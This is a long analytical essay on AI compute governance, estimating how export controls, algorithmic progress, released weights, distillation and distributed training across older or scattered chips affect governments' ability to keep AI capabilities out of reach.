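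The comparison with factories is sound, but the estimate of "a few years" assumes that owners can buy something better. A ban would remove their main reason to switch off old chips that still work. It would also give them strong reasons to repair those chips, cool them well and take parts from broken ones, as the repair shops in Shenzhen suggest. For a global halt, the ten-year row of the table may therefore be more accurate than the three-year row. If a treaty relied on wear to reduce the stock, halving it could take most of a decade, and the treaty would have to control the existing chips in the meantime.

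Domestic production is a different problem because it adds new chips that foreign controls don't reach. If 4 per cent of the world's new computing power escapes control every year, the uncontrolled share stops falling at 4 per cent. China's production is small beside Nvidia's. Even on aggressive assumptions, the Council on Foreign Relations puts Huawei's output of computing power at 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

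A country with 1 million H100-equivalents would need to add at least 2.3 million in a year to hold its share of a stock growing 3.3-fold. To keep the computing power it already has, it only needs to replace chips that break, which in the long run means about 200,000 a year if chips last five years and 100,000 if they last ten. Patel and colleagues forecast that in 2026 China could make enough memory for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, and they presented this as evidence that the controls were working. At their rated speed, those chips equal around 200,000 H100s, which is about enough to maintain a stock of 1 million but far too little to hold its share.

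## Is the goal to keep a lead or to keep a capability out of reach?

A country that can't get new chips falls behind, but as methods improve it can train better models on the chips it has. Whether that should satisfy the governments that cut off its supply depends on whether they wanted to keep a lead or to keep a capability out of its reach.

A frontier-relative goal is to keep some actors behind the most advanced AI at any given time. A fixed-capability goal is to prevent some or all actors from gaining a particular dangerous capability, such as the ability to design a biological weapon, however far the frontier moves.

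If 29,000 H100s ended up outside any government's control, they would make up about 0.15 per cent of the computing power sold by the end of 2025. That share shrinks as the world's stock grows, so a government that only wants to keep its lead can ignore them. But at 40 per cent utilisation, those chips can perform 10^26 operations in 100 days. If a model trained with that many operations can do what the government fears, the control has failed, however many chips the leaders have.

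Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, treat the two goals as parts of different programmes. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. A halt would keep capabilities above a fixed level out of everyone's reach. They contrast it with a national project in which the US would race to build advanced AI and have to stay ahead of other countries. The national project would involve both goals, because the US would also have to keep advanced capabilities away from terrorists.

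### Why efficiency helps leaders and followers alike

Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses this example to introduce a simple model of who gains when training becomes cheaper.

In their model, a developer spends some amount of money, *i*, on computing power. The price of hardware determines how many operations the money buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines how well a model trained with that many operations performs:

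*performance = f_a(f_h(i))*

Here *f_h* turns dollars into operations and *f_a* turns operations into performance. Both improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance each year, so the developers with the largest budgets reach levels nobody has reached before. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020) had described the same two effects for methods that need less data.

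Pilz and colleagues describe how a capability spreads. Large investors get it first. As efficiency improves, companies with moderate budgets can train a model that has it, and eventually individuals can too. By then the large investors have more advanced capabilities.

In practice the leaders' advantage is bigger than this, because their budgets grow too. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Leaders also keep their best methods secret. OpenAI published the details of GPT-2's architecture and data in 2019 but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4.

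Sastry and colleagues use this model to answer the objection that better algorithms will make controls on computing power useless. They argue that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, such as GPT-4's, will fall, but the compute needed to reach the frontier will rise. A few companies will therefore build the most capable models, and governments can regulate those companies through their chips. Sastry and colleagues add that this argument holds only "as long as scaling continues to pay dividends", and that it depends on whether relative or absolute capabilities matter more.

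### If returns to scale flatten

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, think scaling will stop paying. They start from a scaling law, an empirical formula that relates training compute to loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

*L = 1,070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7*

*L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute in FLOP, and no amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7. The comparison is between a developer who always spends $1,000 and one who starts at $1,000 and multiplies that spending by about 3.6 every year. Each year, hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much.

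With these numbers, the gap in loss grows for a little over three years, to about 0.20, and then shrinks to about 0.09 by the tenth year. At that point the richer developer is spending more than 300,000 times as much, but both models are close to the floor. (With the exponent from an older scaling law, the gap keeps growing for about ten years.)

If Pilz and colleagues are right about the leaders' gains flattening, a government could keep its rivals short of chips indefinitely and still lose most of the value of its lead. They note an exception for zero-sum contests such as financial trading, where a tiny advantage can decide who wins. Flattening would not help a government keep a fixed capability out of reach, because more actors would continue to gain access to that capability after the leaders slowed down.

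AI progress doesn't seem to be flattening so far. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the company's loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed these figures for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

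The LessWrong user gw (2026) gives a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. When it solved the problem, it benefited all at once from two years of ordinary research progress and the unused computing power. That seems plausible to me, and it would mean the new rate won't last. But even on that account, OpenAI was still getting large returns in 2026.

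Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) cites GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Two developers' models could therefore reach similar loss and still differ widely in what they can do. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their model holds for reinforcement learning, and their comparison of models by size was inconclusive.

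So the condition set by Sastry and colleagues seems to hold for now, and their argument works for a government that wants to stay ahead or to regulate whoever is ahead. It is much weaker for a government that fears a particular capability, because regulating the leaders can delay the first dangerous model but doesn't stop followers from reaching the same level later. Some dangerous models may not need a leader's budget. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, and 29 H100s can perform that many in 100 days. The 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold for general models.

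### How fast do the methods improve?

How long a control can keep a fixed capability out of reach depends mostly on algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the usual way to measure this progress, which is to plot capability against training compute. A better training method shifts the whole curve to the left. If the new method needs a third of the compute to reach the same capability, its compute efficiency gain is 3, and 10^25 operations now achieve what previously took 3 × 10^25.

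Many estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given AI performance falls are close to threefold a year. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues used models' scores at predicting text and found that this compute halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two later figures. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about threefold from the falling prices of open models, after dividing out the effect of cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold.

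*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites a much wider range, from 3- to 60-fold. The top figure comes from a 2025 post by Scher on "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a level that an earlier model reached. This is the relevant quantity if the goal is to keep a fixed capability out of reach. I expect catch-up to be faster than progress at the frontier, because a follower knows that the level is attainable and can learn from whatever the leaders publish or release, but 60-fold is an extreme estimate.

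Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) guesses that progress in loss alone had recently been somewhat slower than threefold a year, because developers had turned to reinforcement learning and better data, which may improve a model's usefulness much more than its loss. Measuring capability directly has its own problems. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined many tests into one scale and estimated that models improved by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year at a fixed training budget, with a median of about 0.4. They warn that a careless version of the method could produce an "improvement" of about 240 million times (5^12) a year.

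A more basic objection is that the gain may depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One was the switch from older networks called LSTMs to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If so, estimates based on ever-larger models overstate what a small developer gains.

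*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes a small-scale experiment that trained models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 operations. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year. But the tests were fairly easy and the runs were 10 million times smaller than a run of 10^26 operations, so the same rate may not hold for a serious developer.

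One small company has already done much better than that. In September 2026, Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reported matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about 50 times less compute. The run took around half the compute of GPT-3 and cost about $0.5 million. Roughly 45 H100s could do it in 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation. This shows how far a small budget can go with good methods, but it doesn't give a yearly rate because it compares two developers rather than two dates.

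A halt to new chips might slow algorithmic progress. If most of the gains came from scale, they should shrink once clusters stop growing. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that only very tight caps on compute would slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

### From 29,000 chips to a few dozen

As methods improve, reaching a fixed capability takes fewer chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, an H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so a run of 10^26 operations in that time needs about 29,000 H100s. If methods improve by a factor of *a* each year, matching the resulting model after *t* years takes 29,000 / *a*^*t* H100s.

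| Yearly algorithmic progress | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 29,000 | 14,600 | 7,300 | 3,700 | 910 |
| 3-fold | 29,000 | 9,700 | 3,200 | 1,100 | 120 |
| 10-fold | 29,000 | 2,900 | 290 | 29 | under 1 |
| 60-fold | 29,000 | 490 | 8 | under 1 | under 1 |

At threefold progress a year, 120 H100s, or 15 ordinary eight-chip servers, are enough after five years. At tenfold progress, 29 are enough after three. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) makes the same kind of calculation for the recent past: at threefold progress, a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. The paper adds that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year, so the cost falls faster than the number of chips.

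The later columns are less certain because they assume that a method that saves two-thirds of the compute on a huge run saves the same share on a tiny one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a reason to doubt that, and no one knows where the limit is. Still, a regulator who can reliably find every cluster of 1,000 chips has about three years in the threefold case and less than a year in the 60-fold case.

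The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and five more years at that rate would multiply it by about 3,000. With better methods included, the leaders would then have about 760,000 times the effective compute of someone who had just matched today's 10^26 model on 120 chips. That person would not threaten anyone's lead but would have any dangerous capability the 10^26 model had.

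Many companies will reach the capability sooner just by spending more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 developers will have trained 81 models with more than 10^26 operations each.

### A finished model is harder to contain

All this assumes that a follower has to train its own model. If it can get a copy of an existing model's weights, it needs only enough chips to run them.

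Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes a single cluster of a few GPUs. The weights of the largest open models take up about 1 terabyte, which fits in the combined memory of 13 H100s or eight H200s. Small models can run on a gaming card.

Running models is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given level of benchmark performance may be falling 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. It also cites a study that found the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test, MATH 500, but only 3.2-fold on another, AIME 2024. These figures are in dollars, so they combine better methods with cheaper hardware and can't simply replace the rates in the table, but they are more relevant to someone who only wants to use a model.

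A government can't recall weights that a developer has released, and people who download them can change the model. Sastry and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200.

Keeping the weights private is safer but doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose two governments agree that a model is too dangerous to exist, and its developer deletes it. Barnett argues that the other government may have no way to check that it is gone. Training a large model produces many copies, spread over many chips, as well as saved checkpoints. The developer might have kept one, or a thief might have taken one before anybody was watching. Barnett concludes that never training such a model would be far easier than containing it afterwards.

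A follower can also get much of a model's ability without its weights through distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher". The compute used to train the teacher doesn't appear in the student's total. This is awkward for laws such as the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check whether a developer has used distillation or fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) to get around a threshold.

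Extra compute at inference can also help a weak model catch up. The user can let it reason for longer, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests that a model trained with 10^24 operations might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much compute for each answer. Many techniques reach a plateau, although developers are raising those plateaus quickly. Ord doubts that a model of GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times its normal compute.

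Using 10,000 times as much compute for every answer would ruin a chatbot company that was short of chips, but it might not bother someone who needs only one good answer, such as a working design for a weapon. Barnett argues, more hopefully, that if dangerous performance takes a great deal of inference compute, only large clusters can supply it, and a government that monitors such clusters would already be watching.

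### What a delay is worth

Defenders of controls can accept nearly all of this and still argue that a delay is useful. Pilz and colleagues argue that the companies with the most compute will usually discover a dangerous capability first, and that society can use the time before others acquire it to prepare. For example, a company whose model is good at finding security flaws can help fix them before attackers with weaker models can exploit them.

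How long a control delays an actor depends on how fast methods improve. If the control leaves the actor with a tenth of the compute needed for a dangerous model, the actor has to wait until methods become ten times more efficient. That takes about two years if efficiency improves threefold a year, one year if it improves tenfold, and seven months if it improves 60-fold. If the actor has only a hundredth of the compute, each wait doubles.

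Released models can shorten the delay. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that fit on a consumer GPU were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. In the table, at threefold progress, a follower with 120 chips needs five years to retrain a model of today's 10^26 level. If that year-long lag holds, the follower could download a roughly equivalent model after one year. So I think decisions about releasing weights may matter more for keeping a fixed capability out of reach than the last few thousand smuggled chips, at least while companies keep releasing models this close to the frontier.

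Whether a year is enough depends on the danger. In cybersecurity, defenders with better models and more chips have an advantage, since they can search for flaws on a larger scale. Defenders may lack this advantage in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defence because biological weapons look much easier to build than to defend against.

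The time is also useless if nobody knows it has started. Developers don't always find a model's dangerous capabilities before release, and Pilz and colleagues warn that some may become apparent only once the public, including malicious users, has access. They therefore want governments to require thorough testing by the largest developers and to set up ways to share the results.

They recommend that governments prepare early to restrict the spread of capabilities that strongly favour the attacker. Chip controls alone probably can't restrict that spread for long. Barnett expects that governments wanting to restrain AI progress for more than a few months would also have to restrict some AI research, which would be much harder to verify than a count of chips.

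## What is lost by training on older, weaker or scattered chips?

Someone who wants to train a model outside a government's control probably won't have thousands of H100s in one building. They may have A100s from 2020, chips that Nvidia weakened to meet US limits, Huawei's Ascends, or a few hundred chips in each of several cities. The number they need is

*chips = operations ÷ (seconds × rated speed × utilisation)*

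The H100-equivalent already accounts for an older chip's lower rated speed. Most of the other handicaps lower utilisation, which it ignores.

### Why chips fall short of their rated speed

Nvidia's A100 data sheet lists a speed of 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The comparable speed for the H100 is 990 trillion, about 3.2 times as high. Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion for the H100, but that figure assumes the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros, which ordinary training can't count on.

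Memory limits how much of a model fits on one chip. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 16 bytes for every parameter, or weight, because the chips also store corrections and running averages. By that rule, a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek's V3, fills 134 chips with 80 gigabytes each, before counting any training data. A developer using the 40-gigabyte version of Nvidia's A100 would need twice as many. Splitting the model across more chips increases the data they have to pass to each other.

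Chips also lose time fetching numbers from memory. The A100 reads about 2 terabytes a second and the H100 3.35, so when memory is the bottleneck the H100 is only about 1.6 times as fast. An A100 can do about 150 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, and an H100 almost 300, so the H100 is more likely to be idle while it waits for data. Memory speed matters most for inference, so old chips compare better with new ones there than in training. Nvidia's H20 is an extreme example of a chip better suited to inference than to training. It beats an H100 at inference but performs only 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days would take about 196,000 H20s at 40 per cent utilisation.

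Older chips also have slower links. Inside a server, an A100 can exchange 600 gigabytes a second with its neighbours, while an H100 can exchange 900. If a training step takes eight seconds of computing and then two seconds of data exchange that can't overlap with it, utilisation falls from 40 per cent to 32 per cent.

Newer chips can also work with shorter numbers. An H100 does 8-bit floating-point arithmetic at twice its 16-bit speed, and the A100 doesn't support that format. A developer who can train mostly in 8-bit numbers therefore gains up to another factor of two in speed by using H100s. The A100 also uses about 1.8 times as much electricity per 16-bit operation as an H100.

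The last handicap comes from numbers alone. If one chip fails every so often, a cluster of *N* chips fails *N* times as often. Meta's H100s had one GPU-related failure per chip every nine years, and at that rate a cluster of 13,000 chips runs for about six hours between failures and one of 93,000 for about 50 minutes. (A100s may be somewhat sturdier than newer chips, which would narrow the difference.)

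In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) simulated how chip failures affect a large training run at Google. They made the harsh assumption that each chip fails once a year, and measured "goodput", the share of the cluster's time spent on useful training steps. With 150,000 chips, goodput was 72 per cent if every failure stopped the whole run and 88 per cent if the run could continue on the healthy chips. With 2.4 million chips, the figures were 18 and 40 per cent.

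### One training run on three generations of chips

The table below compares the chips for a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days, assuming every chip runs at 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's.

| | A100 (80 GB) | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 312 | 990 | 2,250 |
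| Maximum power per chip | 400 W | 700 W | 1,000 W |
| Chips needed | 93,000 | 29,000 | 13,000 |
| Power for the chips | 37 MW | 20 MW | 13 MW |
| Electricity over 100 days | 89 GWh | 49 GWh | 31 GWh |
| Cost at 10 cents per kWh | $8.9 million | $4.9 million | $3.1 million |

Cooling and the rest of each server could roughly double the electricity used, but electricity would still be a small part of the bill. In *Orion-100B*, a report from the AI company Macrocosmos, Cruz gives mid-2026 rental prices of $1.25 an hour for an A100 and about $50 an hour for a server with eight B200s. At those prices, the run costs $278 million on A100s and $193 million on B200s. It would cost the same on H100s as on B200s if each H100 rented for about $2.75 an hour.

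Using A100s, which have one-seventh of the speed, makes the run only 44 per cent more expensive, because their price has already fallen. Someone who already owns the A100s pays even less, since the extra cost is mainly electricity. Finding 93,000 A100s and putting them in one place is harder. Cruz's price is for single chips from several providers, and renting that many at once would push it up.

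Assuming equal utilisation favours the A100s, though, because their cluster has seven times as many chips to link and seven times as many that can fail. If each failure stopped the run, a loss like the one in Google's simulation at 150,000 chips would cut utilisation from 40 per cent to about 29. At 30 per cent, the run takes 124,000 A100s, 50 MW and $371 million in rent, nearly twice the cost of the B200s. If the B200s can also do the work in 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, the run needs only about 6,400 of them, and the number of A100s needed to match each B200 rises from 7 to 19. Few real runs would gain that much, because some of the arithmetic has to stay at higher precision.

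### What Chinese developers have paid

DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024 on H800s. The H800 is an H100 whose links Nvidia had slowed from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second to satisfy the first US limits. IFP notes that it was on the market for nearly seven months before the US government blocked its sale. DeepSeek's technical report gives 2.79 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days, and a cost of $5.6 million at $2 an hour. (IFP's figure of four months is hard to square with this.)

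Training a model takes about six operations per active parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The chips therefore ran at about a third of their rated 16-bit speed, which is respectable for any cluster.

The slow links mostly meant more engineering work for DeepSeek. It reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, about 15 per cent, for managing communication. It also wrote its own schedule for overlapping communication with arithmetic, and did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers. However, the H800 was a mild test of training on weaker chips, since it did arithmetic as fast as the H100. Training V3 also took only a thirtieth of 10^26 operations, on a cluster one-fourteenth the size of the H100 cluster in the table, so the same methods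 may not work as well with 30,000 chips.

Tencent seems to have accepted either slower training or legal risk. IFP thinks it probably trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. IFP calculates that this would have taken at least four months on a cluster small enough to stay below the US threshold for a supercomputer, about 2,700 H20s.

Huawei makes up for slower chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascend 910Cs with optical cables. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in 2025 that the system had about 1.7 times the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack but used almost four times as much power, or 2.3 times as much per operation.

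Huawei's engineers reported in 2025 that they had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. They first achieved 18.9 per cent of the chips' rated speed, and reached 30 per cent after rewriting much of the software. If a developer got 30 per cent from Ascend 910Cs, each rated at 0.77 of an H100's speed, a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days would take about 51,000 chips. That is between 6 and 25 per cent of the Ascend chips made in 2025, depending on the production estimate. In CloudMatrix systems they would draw about 74 MW, and the electricity for the run would cost around $18 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

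The chips themselves are expensive to make. An opinion piece from the Asia Society cites estimates that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent and yields only about a third as many working chips. A government that wants domestic chips badly enough can subsidise their production.

The engineering effort required is less predictable. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips and failed to complete a run, even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference. Huawei was able to train a large model on its own chips that same year, so the hardware was evidently capable of it. DeepSeek's trouble suggests that an outside team can't simply buy the chips and work as it did before. Other developers have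 since completed smaller projects on Ascends. In January 2026, Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on those chips.

In 2025, engineers at Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, trained a model with 290 billion parameters on several kinds of accelerator, some of them lower-specification. They estimated that training on a trillion tokens this way cost 5.1 million yuan, 20 per cent less than the 6.35 million it would cost on high-performance chips. They also reported sudden jumps in the model's error after small changes in hardware or design, and had to find the cause of each one.

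### When fast and slow chips share a run

In ordinary training, every chip processes its part of a batch of data, and no chip starts the next step until all of them have finished. A mixed cluster therefore runs at the speed of its slowest chip. Suppose a developer has 1,000 H100s, adds 1,000 A100s, and gives every chip the same amount of work. All 2,000 chips now run at the A100's pace, with a combined speed equal to 630 H100s, so the cluster is slower than the original 1,000 H100s alone.

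Giving faster chips more work can reduce this loss. With a perfect split, the same cluster would equal about 1,315 H100s, but the split is never perfect because chips also differ in memory and links, and their speeds vary from minute to minute.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested a different remedy, letting faster chips continue without waiting for slower ones. They divided a run between eight groups of Google TPUs, four from one generation and four from another, and adjusted the number of chips in each group to make their speeds more even. The slowest groups still trailed the fastest by 18 per cent, and the researchers added a further 10 per cent of random variation. Goodput was 84 per cent when every group waited for all the others, and 100 per cent when the system combined results from whichever groups were ready.

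When the system updated as soon as a single group reported, the model's average score on tests with images fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding a short grace period, so that more groups could report in time, brought the score back to 37.0 without lowering goodput.

This is encouraging for anyone with a mixture of chips, but the model had only 2 billion parameters and the run took about 3 × 10^20 operations, roughly 300,000 times fewer than 10^26. The two generations also came from one company and shared the same software, so a cluster of Nvidia and Huawei chips would be much harder to train on. Pluralis, a company that develops tools for shared training, reports training a larger model, with 7.5 billion parameters, over the internet on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards of different types.

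### Training across distant sites

Distance matters much less for an organisation that can lay its own cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run of 5 × 10^28 operations, 100 times the size of Grok 4's, across 23 sites in the eastern United States joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The sites would exchange results at every step, as in an ordinary cluster. Light travels the whole distance in 24 milliseconds, so the main problem is the volume of data. Epoch AI estimates that a network with enough capacity would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. Exchanging results would add at most five days to a 100-day run.

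Training over the public internet is far too slow if the chips exchange results at every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek V3 this way would take 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second.

Researchers get around this by communicating less often. In DiLoCo, a method from Google, each site has its own copy of the model and trains it alone for a number of steps, often between 30 and 500. The sites then compare how far their copies have moved:

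*shared change = average of (old shared weights − each site's new weights)*

A second optimisation step uses this average to update the shared model, and every site continues training from the updated version. With 30 steps between exchanges, the sites send about a thirtieth as much data. Later versions send the model in pieces while training continues, and round the numbers to 4 bits. In a simulation of eight data centres training a model with 5 billion parameters, Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that ordinary training needed a bandwidth of 183 gigabits a second to spend 90 per cent of its time computing. Their version of DiLoCo needed 3 gigabits a second, or 0.75 with 4-bit numbers.

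The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the final model can be slightly worse. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect at different model sizes. With eight copies, the loss in predicting text was 3.9 per cent higher than in ordinary training for a model with 35 million parameters, but only 1.1 per cent higher for one with 2.4 billion. With two copies, the larger model did very slightly better than it did with ordinary training. Test runs at 4 and 10 billion parameters fitted the trend.

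Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo beats ordinary training even with a single copy of the model, where there is nothing to communicate between sites. Part of the benefit therefore comes from DiLoCo's second optimisation step, which a developer with one big cluster can also use. At 2.4 billion parameters, DiLoCo with eight copies is about 1.5 per cent worse than with one.

Offsetting a loss increase of about one per cent takes a lot of extra compute. From these results, Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as losing a third of the training compute. If the same pattern held up to 10,000 sites, which nobody has tested, the run would need six times as many operations. The penalty may be smaller for large models, given the trend that Charles and colleagues found. At 9 billion parameters, Douillard, Rush and colleagues saw almost no difference on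 standard tests between ordinary training and training with eight copies of the model.

They also trained a model with 12 billion parameters at separate sites across the United States, and training ran about as fast as in one data centre. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a summary for Google DeepMind, says the sites needed only 2 to 5 gigabits a second and that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. The paper itself calls the comparison somewhat contrived, since a company planning a conventional run would have reserved far more bandwidth.

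Public runs over the internet have grown quickly:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Hardware | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | up to 112 H100s | 82% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | usually 130 to 160 B200s | 94.5% |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 48 A100s | 82% |

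*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the most substantial of these scattered training runs. Anyone with a server of eight B200 chips could join, and at least 70 participants did, though no more than 20 contributed at once. Each computed for 20 minutes, then spent 70 seconds exchanging results compressed more than 146-fold. The finished model did about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023, which trained on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored higher on a test of general knowledge (67.1 against 65.6 per cent) and lower on one of common sense (80.6 against 84.3 per cent).

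The last column of the table overstates how efficient these runs were, because a chip that is computing may still be far below its rated speed. The batch sizes that Lidin and colleagues give imply that Covenant's B200s reached only about 22 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed overall. For Orion-100B, Cruz reports 31 per cent while the chips were training, or about 65 per cent of what the same chips would reach side by side. Including the pauses for synchronisation, the figure is 25 per cent.

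In the other two runs, every participant needed enough memory for a whole copy of the model. Orion-100B's designers instead cut the model into 16 stages and put each on a single A100. They spread the chips over five US data centres and compressed the data passing between stages 64-fold. They stopped after two days to save money, so the run shows that the method works at this size but gives very little evidence about the quality of the model it would produce. Cruz believes it was the largest run of its kind over the open internet, but 0G, a rival company, says its own framework had already scaled to 107 billion parameters.

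Training runs over the internet are still far smaller than frontier runs. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth as many operations as Grok 4. Epoch AI found that the largest internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had grown fivefold, and that internet runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. It doubts they will catch up this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies can't gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at its peak. Barnett concludes that distributed training is a serious weakness for rules based on cluster size, because the size of each cluster becomes a less reliable guide to the size of the model it is helping to train.

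However, training takes many more chips when they are scattered across many small sites. If training across 10,000 small sites took six times as many operations, and the chips ran at Covenant's 22 per cent instead of 40, the 13,000 B200s in the earlier example would become about 140,000. A few large sites linked by good cables would need only slightly more than 13,000.

### How far money can go

A developer can overcome most of these penalties by spending more money. It can buy more chips to make up for slow arithmetic or small memory, pay for the extra electricity, lay fibre, and hire engineers to deal with weak links and frequent failures. This often costs less than the chips' weakness suggests, because weak chips are cheap.

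Extra chips can shorten a training run only up to a point. Each training step starts from the result of the one before, so adding chips helps only by letting each step process more data at once. Beyond a certain amount, called the critical batch size, more data per step hardly helps. For a hypothetical run of 5 × 10^28 operations, Epoch AI estimates that the limit is about 1.1 billion tokens per step. The run then takes 1.8 million steps, and to finish in 100 days, each must take less than five seconds. A developer whose chips or links are too slow for that has to accept a longer run, however many chips it adds.

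The total number of chips is a firmer limit. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned about 1 million H100-equivalents, and smugglers had brought in perhaps another 660,000. If all of these chips were used to train one model for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, they would perform about 6 × 10^27 operations. That is over ten times what Grok 4's training took, but only about a ninth of what Epoch AI's hypothetical training run would take. Even perfect networking would not close that gap, because it would only let a developer use the chips it has.

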